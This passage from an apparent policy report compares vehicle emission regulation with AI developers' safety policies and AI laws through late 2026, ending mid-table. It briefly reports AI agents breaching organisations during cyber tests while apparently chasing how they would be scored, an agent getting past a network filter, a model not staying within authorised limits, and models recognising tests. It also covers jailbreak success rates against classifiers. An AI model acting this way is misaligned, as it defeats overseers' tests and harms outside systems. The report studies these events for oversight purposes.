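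The second ruling made little practical difference. Navistar had announced in July 2012 that it would switch to selective catalytic reduction, and the EPA told the court that the company's engines would comply by the beginning of 2014. Neither ruling settled how large a fair fee would have been.

### How a fee differs from a delay

Congress authorised these fees in 1977, after the dispute over suspending the car limits had shown how hard it was to enforce a standard that some companies could not meet. By law, the fee has to increase over time, depend on how far the engine exceeds the limit, and remove any competitive disadvantage for companies that comply.

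To see why the last condition matters, suppose a clean engine costs $6,000 more to build than an old one (an invented figure), and customers will not pay extra for it.

| Relief for the company that missed the limit | Its extra cost per engine | Extra cost for a rival that complies | Rival's cost disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with no fee | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Fee of $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
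| Fee of $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | None |

A delay leaves the rival with no reward for its research, as the appeal court had feared would happen to Ford in 1973. A fee of $6,000 lets the rival compete on equal terms from then on, but the rival does not recover its research spending. If the research cost $300 million and the company sells 100,000 engines, the fee would have to be $3,000 higher to cover it. A regulator who counts only the cost of building the device will therefore set the fee too low to reward the company that developed it.

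The regulator also has to find out what compliance costs, but the companies that know have reasons to mislead it, since those that complied want a high fee and the one that missed the limit wants a low one. Before the October 2002 deadline, the EPA found that compliance would cost much more than it had expected, and proposed raising the fee for one type of engine from about $2,000 to almost $7,500. The final fees were lower than proposed but well above the original ones. Still, congressional auditors found that four of the five makers that met the deadline lost market share to companies that paid fees or were exempt. This could be because the fees were too low or because buyers distrusted the new engines.

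A regulator who wants firms to explore several technologies has some reason to help a company in Navistar's position, because some firms will probably choose badly, and fewer will try an unusual method if failure would put them out of business. But Navistar could have bought or copied a working technology by 2012, and its competitors had invested without knowing that a fee would be available. If the EPA had announced the fee in 2001, every company could have considered it when choosing what to develop.

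### Volkswagen

Volkswagen later used the truck makers' method in cars. Starting with the 2009 models, it sold diesels in America with software that detected the laboratory test and reduced the emission controls at other times. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied.

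Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, and the EPA made the case public on the 18th of that month. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, nearly $5,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars involved in the United States.

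The university had developed portable measuring equipment for the road tests that the 1998 truck settlements required, so those settlements helped expose Volkswagen's cheating, even though they had not deterred it.

### Stricter limits need better tests

Suppose real compliance costs c for each engine, cheating costs g, and a company that is caught pays a penalty of F. If the probability of getting caught is x, cheating is cheaper when

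g + xF < c

In an invented example, cheating software costs $50, the penalty for getting caught is $10,000, and compliance costs $1,000. A company then saves money on average by cheating if its chance of getting caught is below 9.5%. If a stricter limit raises the cost of compliance to $5,000, that threshold rises to 49.5%. To keep compliance cheaper than cheating, the regulator then has to catch cheats about five times as often or impose a much larger penalty.

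A fixed laboratory test treats companies equally and lets them know in advance what they have to achieve. But engineers can design for its exact conditions, and software may be able to recognise them. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently under evaluation. Adding more published tests makes gaming them harder but not impossible. Unannounced tests of randomly chosen products in ordinary use are much harder to design around.

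Wider testing also makes the limit stricter. An engineer at General Motors objected that the 1998 settlements would require a truck to meet the same limits uphill with a full load on a hot day as downhill and nearly empty on a cool one. This objection justifies a separate allowance for extreme conditions, such as the cap of 1.25 times the limit, announced early enough for engineers to plan for it, but it doesn't justify leaving highway driving out of the test. Companies have more to gain by cheating when limits are tighter, so a regulator should increase the number of unannounced and in-use tests each time it tightens a limit.

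## AI developers' own staged commitments, 2023–2026

AI developers have mostly written their own safety rules, run their own tests and decided what to do about the results, whereas a diesel engine maker cannot sell its engines in America without a government certificate. The longest-running of these self-written policies is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI). Most of what outsiders know about the effects of Anthropic's policy comes from the company or its employees.

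### The if-then design of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments, as the company explained when it announced the third version (Anthropic, 2026). The company sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. If a model could help people make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards such models would need.

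Anthropic was supposed to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic meant the policy as a forcing function, since staff who wanted to launch a model would need the safeguards first. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that evidence of a dangerous ability would persuade governments to act. It expected to need governments' help at the policy's highest levels, where safeguards might have to withstand state-backed attackers.

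The first year showed some of the difficulties of self-enforcement, since the company that broke the rules also judged the breaches and changed the rules. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. The lapses were small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

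### A wider escape clause

The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

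In a close race, a rival will often meet that condition. If, to use an invented number, there were an 80% chance of a less careful rival reaching the threshold at about the same time, Anthropic would have a firm duty to pause in only 20% of cases, even if it always kept its word. Anthropic could also decide for itself whether its escape clause applied, whereas a carmaker seeking a delay under the Clean Air Act of 1970 had to convince the EPA that it deserved one.

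Holden Karnofsky wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments and helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. In February 2026 he published his assessment of what the earlier versions had achieved. He had a stake in that assessment, because his criticisms of those versions were also his argument for version 3.0.

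Karnofsky says he never expected such policies to lead to a long voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were.

### Classifiers against weapons misuse

Karnofsky's best example of success is Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous material, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. The output classifier updates its score as the answer appears, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

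Anthropic published test results for the filters in early 2025. In a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round a model's safeguards, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A 4.4% success rate still means 440 successes in 10,000 attempts, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

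1 − 0.956¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

Real attempts are not independent, and a company can block an account that keeps trying. This is one reason the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 combined the filters with controls on who gets access, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to newly discovered weaknesses.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky thinks researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required robust protection, and that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without a similar policy. He attributes much of the effect to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and partners that offered the model on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The policy gave all of them a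 public goal and one officer who could push them to meet it.

This is plausible, but only people inside the company can judge how much would have happened anyway. Anthropic says that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or the idea may have been obvious enough that they reached it independently. Filters already existed in 2023, and the policy required a much more robust version. That requirement is comparable to the early sulphur standards for power stations.

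Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company therefore applied burdensome safeguards without knowing how large the danger was, as a precautionary rule is meant to require.

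### Mixed results on security

The policy also made Anthropic work harder on protecting its model weights. One of the main measures was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a hypothetical one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days.

Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected duller work on general security. A later disclosure gives that worry some support. In November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Some of the flaws may have been too hard to find before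 such tools existed, so the number does not prove that Anthropic had been careless.

People at Anthropic also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on data leaving its systems. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. It may have been a sensible correction, but an outside regulator would at least have asked why Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply.

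### Distant levels and pressure on risk assessment

The higher levels worked worst. Karnofsky understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and perhaps safeguards that such attackers could not bypass. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time unless the company paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models severely enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concluded that SL5, the most demanding security standard in the report, was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

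Staff therefore lost the urgency they had felt about ASL-3. They could gamble on very ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement came late. The investment model described earlier predicts this behavior when a firm's chance of success is very low.

The requirement also affected how Anthropic assessed its models. If the company decided that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop development while its rivals continued. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities in question or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. His account is first-hand evidence of an incentive to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

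Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for automated research. If a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified and reduced the most immediate risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. An outsider cannot tell from this sequence whether Anthropic was fixing a badly designed test or avoiding one it was about to fail.

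### Version 3.0 and later revisions

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the language that had committed Anthropic to pausing, and separated what the company would do on its own from what it thought every developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this structure:

| If models can... | Anthropic plans to... | It recommends that every developer... |
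|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that small groups will not become much more dangerous |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Extend the argument to well-funded groups, probably with security against state attackers |
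| Carry out sabotage in important settings | Report on the models' behaviour and how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Finish several security, monitoring and testing projects | Extend the arguments to state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic separated the two because, in its view, a careful developer that stops alone may leave the lead to less careful ones. It would still delay development if it had a model at the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. This condition is narrow, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it is met. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the costs were comparable. It did not lower the protections already in place.

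The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The report explains whether Anthropic thinks the models' benefits justify their risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

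A Risk Report resembles a safety case in form, but it does not have to conclude that the models are safe enough. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its discussion of misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the assessment might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

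Anthropic released four more versions by July. Version 3.1 clarified the research threshold and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Such frequent revision can help the policy incorporate new knowledge quickly, but it gives staff less reason to treat any version as fixed. Karnofsky replies that changing the policy is harder than it looks, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

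### "Ambitious but achievable" targets

Karnofsky concludes from these results that a forcing function works best when its target is "ambitious but achievable". Critics object that Anthropic has removed the penalty that made its targets matter. One critic, thezvi, sees almost no meaningful commitments left on decisions about releasing models in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic promises a good argument but also decides what counts as one.

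The investment condition from the earlier section, qL > c + R/p, where qL is the expected penalty, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose, using invented figures in millions of dollars, that complying costs 20 (c) and research costs 10 (R). A pause would cost the company 2,000, but staff see only a 10% chance of one, so the expected penalty is 200. Missing a Roadmap goal would do 60 worth of damage through embarrassment and lost trust, and the chance of that loss is 90%, so the expected penalty is 54.

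| Chance that research succeeds | Expected penalty needed | Threat of a pause (200) | Roadmap (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.5 | Invests | Invests |
| 10% | 120 | Invests | Does not invest |
| 2% | 520 | Does not invest | Does not invest |

Both policies provide enough incentive for the achievable project but not for the nearly hopeless one. They differ on the project with a 10% chance of success, which is where a regulator might most want a technology-forcing rule to work. But if staff saw only a 2% chance of a pause, its expected penalty would be 40, and the Roadmap would be at least as effective on every project. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether people at Anthropic ever believed the company would pause. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from having a public goal that leaders supported, which the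 Roadmap preserves.

The model leaves out two of the disputed effects. A pause could have warned governments, and Williams and Freund think a report admitting high risk would attract much less attention than a pause. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone today, it would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. The model also treats the goal as given, but Anthropic chooses its own Roadmap goals. A company that grades itself has a reason to choose goals it already expects to meet.

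Williams and Freund were initially negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They preferred an honest admission over a promise Anthropic would not keep, though they feared that other developers would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also thought the company could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, which would have been cheap and easy to check.

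The debate continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its promise to slow or stop. Amodei responded by listing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content. The blogger agreed that these decisions had disadvantaged Anthropic, but thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Such decisions suggest that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses without a binding rule, but they give no basis for predicting when it will do so next.

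### How Anthropic graded its Roadmap

Readers can use the Roadmap to check some of this. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal, so they can compare what the company promised in February with what it reported by 19 October.

| Goal | Original target | Anthropic's own grade |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no new public goal followed |
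| Start one to three unusual security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Check training data and models against Claude's constitution, its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Build an internal method that finds weaknesses in the classifiers at least as well as outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |

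The last goal gives the best evidence of invention. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways round its classifiers, and it wanted an automated system that could do at least as well as all of them combined. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months. In February, Anthropic had called this a research problem that it was only moderately confident of solving, so the target was difficult but seemed achievable. Nobody outside the company has yet confirmed the result, though Anthropic plans to publish more detail.

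One of the security projects also produced something new for Anthropic, a prototype that checks whether an answer comes from a particular set of weights. The prototype, which runs on live products, was built because Anthropic feared that an attacker might secretly alter a model after training. The other project explored what research would be like under extreme security. Anthropic moved its first deadline from May to September to free people for ordinary security work, then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goal without focusing on the physical controls it had planned.

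The retired goal concerned alignment, making sure that a model does not act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and made more use of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. That is a reasonable ground for dropping a check, but once the goal was retired, the company had no dated goal for alignment, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

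Anthropic (2026) still had other dated goals in its October Roadmap. By January 2027 it aims to investigate some cyberattacks with almost no human help and to have AI review comprehensive records of its development work. By July 2027 it aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements. These goals are more useful to an outside observer than the old ASL-4, because each has a description and a date. They are also much closer to known technology.

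### The research threshold in November 2026

One way to meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's new policy is for AI to double the pace of progress. Version 3.4 counts the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in effective scale, a year at double pace brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

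METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

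METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further in a personal reading, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

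Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of the company's prospectus. In the first, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold. In the second, filed on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

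Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an admission no longer forced it to stop. The November decision fits his prediction, but it also fits the critics' view, because declaring the threshold met was easier when so little followed automatically. Under the old policy, meeting a similar threshold would have required safeguards that Karnofsky thought could not be achieved in time. Anthropic would have had to pause, use its escape clause or argue that it had not met the threshold.

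Version 3.4 instead listed projects that Anthropic would complete at this threshold, without setting a deadline in the policy itself. By 10 November the company had finished the automated search for weaknesses, and it considered the unusual security projects broadly achieved. It had retired its alignment goal three weeks earlier, although it still assessed new models for alignment. Its Roadmap gave it until January to finish setting up monitoring of internal development. Anthropic had therefore reached the threshold before all the planned safeguards were ready, a situation in which the 2023 policy called for a pause.

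METR's review is the best independent evidence on the policy so far, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version. METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected its findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster too.

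### OpenAI's Critical cyber level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also an if-then policy. The April 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and must publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them.

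The framework had its first Critical case in 2026. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out this level for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

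The Critical level therefore led to tighter controls and a restricted release, but not a long halt. OpenAI gave the rating when it already had a version it considered safe to release. It is hard to say how much the framework contributed, because the company was also responding to a serious incident.

### Pauses in the summer and autumn

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. METR's August investigation found that about 700 agents took part and that their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would score them. Anthropic blamed badly configured tests for its own incidents, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The table shows the main stops that followed these incidents and Anthropic's later delay.

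| Company | Background | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, summer | Breaches during its own tests | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past a network filter during training | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
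| Anthropic, November | A decision to raise its standards | The start of training for its next generation of models | At least six weeks |

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India) traced the September pause to an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters), OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

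Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November and wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reported more specifically that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

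Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These moves are a more informative signal than a statement of concern, because those people would otherwise have been improving Anthropic's products. They also resemble the minimum staffing commitment that Williams and Freund suggested, except that Anthropic has not promised how long the staff will stay in those roles.

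HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI likewise said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot check either condition without knowing what would satisfy each company. The goal for finding weaknesses in classifiers included an explicit comparison with human testers. A similar test for resuming training would make these pauses more credible.

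Investors did not seem to mind the delay. HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 8%. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that a pause costs a company little, but it still counts somewhat against the argument that a company can't stop for a few weeks without heavy losses.

### New safeguards or wider use of known ones

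Most of the work Amodei described for the delay uses known methods, though AI now does some of it faster. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is fixing flaws in its software and is replacing outside software with its own. These measures may reduce risk a great deal, but engineers at other secure organisations would recognise all of them.

Other parts are closer to research. Anthropic is trying to improve alignment by changing its training data and the environments in which models practise tasks. Before adopting a major change to its algorithms, it also plans to assess whether the change would make models harder to monitor. A hundred people working for six weeks, or about 12 person-years, can install many controls, but that is a short time to work on an open scientific problem. The staff may do more if they remain in their new jobs after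 training restarts.

The clearest inventions, the automated search for weaknesses and the check on where answers come from, preceded the November delay. Both came from dated Roadmap goals that Anthropic thought it could reach. The earlier classifiers came from a stricter policy, under which Anthropic at least claimed it would stop without them. Achievable targets have therefore produced new tools under both kinds of policy, but neither kind has yet produced security that could withstand attacks by the strongest states.

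More staff and stricter filters may contain a model that exceeds its authority, but making it reliably stay within its limits may require a method nobody has. If OpenAI keeps its shelved model off the market until it has such a method, it will have imposed a technology-forcing standard on itself. If it releases the model with tighter restrictions, as it did with the first Astra, the pause will have led mainly to wider use of safeguards it already knew how to build.

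## Laws and bills on frontier AI: disclosure first or proof of safety first

Laws constrain AI developers more firmly than the developers' own safety policies, which they can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The European Union and three large American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and in December 2026 members of Congress were considering much stricter bills. The existing laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Some of the bills would bar developers from releasing a model until someone has shown that it is safe enough.

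A safety law can require disclosure, a process or a result. A restaurant, for example, might have to publish its hygiene plan, pay for a monthly inspection, or keep the bacteria in its food below a set limit. It could meet the first two requirements with a dirty kitchen, so only the limit could make it look for a better way to clean.

### Four laws that set no level of safety

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes as they stood in June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and act to reduce them. The American start dates in the table come from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules.

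| Law | Start date | Disclosure | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Evaluate models, reduce risks and protect the weights |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents, usually within 15 days | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and protect whistleblowers |
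| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents, usually within 15 days | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and undergo a yearly audit |

None of these laws sets how safe a model has to be. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest. Signatories have to judge that a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, but they choose the criteria themselves. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, but the developer can amend it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

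California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $600 million.

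The state laws also apply to few companies. California and New York place their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earn at least $500 million a year. Using outside estimates, CSIS counted three models of that size in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, which covers about fifteen more models, and its AI Office can extend those duties to smaller models it considers dangerous. These counts are uncertain because developers often keep their training figures secret.

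According to CSIS, the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did, though not necessarily what every company did. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. In another rating, the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management. The laws may therefore push weaker companies towards the practices of better ones, much as a "reasonably available" emission limit does for an old factory, but they don't require companies to develop new safeguards.

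### Stricter duties that legislators dropped

Legislators tried to impose stricter requirements. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The legislature added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but that provision was also dropped.

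CSIS thinks industry opposition explains much of this, and suggests that other states copied California once it had settled on a mild version. The deployment bar was the provision most likely to force new technology, because a developer with a dangerous model would have had to find better safeguards or stay out of New York. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to give only selected organisations access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have decided differently.

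State AI laws also depend on the federal government allowing them, as California's electric car mandate did. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court. Two months later his staff told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". A disclosure law demands little new technology, but the bill still died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

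### Marking AI-generated content

One duty in the EU AI Act looks more like technology forcing. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that a machine can detect that it is artificial, and the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

Text is the hardest to mark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. For each new word, the system uses a secret rule to sort the possible words into favoured and other words, then picks favoured words more often than an ordinary writer would. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words.

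Suppose half of all words are favoured at each step. An ordinary passage of 200 words will contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If the system picks favoured words 70% of the time, its passage will contain about 140, which is more than five standard deviations above 100 and almost never happens by chance. But a marked message of 20 words would contain about 14, and roughly one in 17 ordinary messages of that length has at least that many. If somebody rewords the longer passage until only 110 favoured words remain, about one in 11 ordinary passages of the same length would have at least as many. This method therefore can't reliably mark short messages or heavily edited text.

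The EU AI Act requires marks on AI-generated text to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and tells companies to consider costs and the state of the art. A law that demanded reliable marks without that qualification would be a technology-forcing standard. The Act is closer to the federal car emission limits before 1970, which were also tied to existing technology. It will mainly spread the best marks that already exist, although it also creates a ratchet effect, since a company that publishes a sturdier mark changes what regulators can call feasible. The EU could force more invention by setting a measurable target, for instance that detectors find 95% of reworded 200-word passages and wrongly flag no more than one human passage in 10,000.

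### The postponed high-risk duties

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

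The European Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. The EU was late with its own part of the work, but the delay doesn't show that it set an impossible target, because the companies' duties are largely about process, such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. Still, a company that had prepared on time gained nothing over one that had waited. The American car law at least made companies show good faith before they could get an extra year, and the EPA set interim limits for that year.

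Companies will probably expect the next European deadline to be flexible. Frontier developers have less reason to expect this, because the EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

### Proposals in Congress

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported a month later that lawmakers had many proposals but no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The table shows the main proposals as of early December.

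| Proposal | Stage | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
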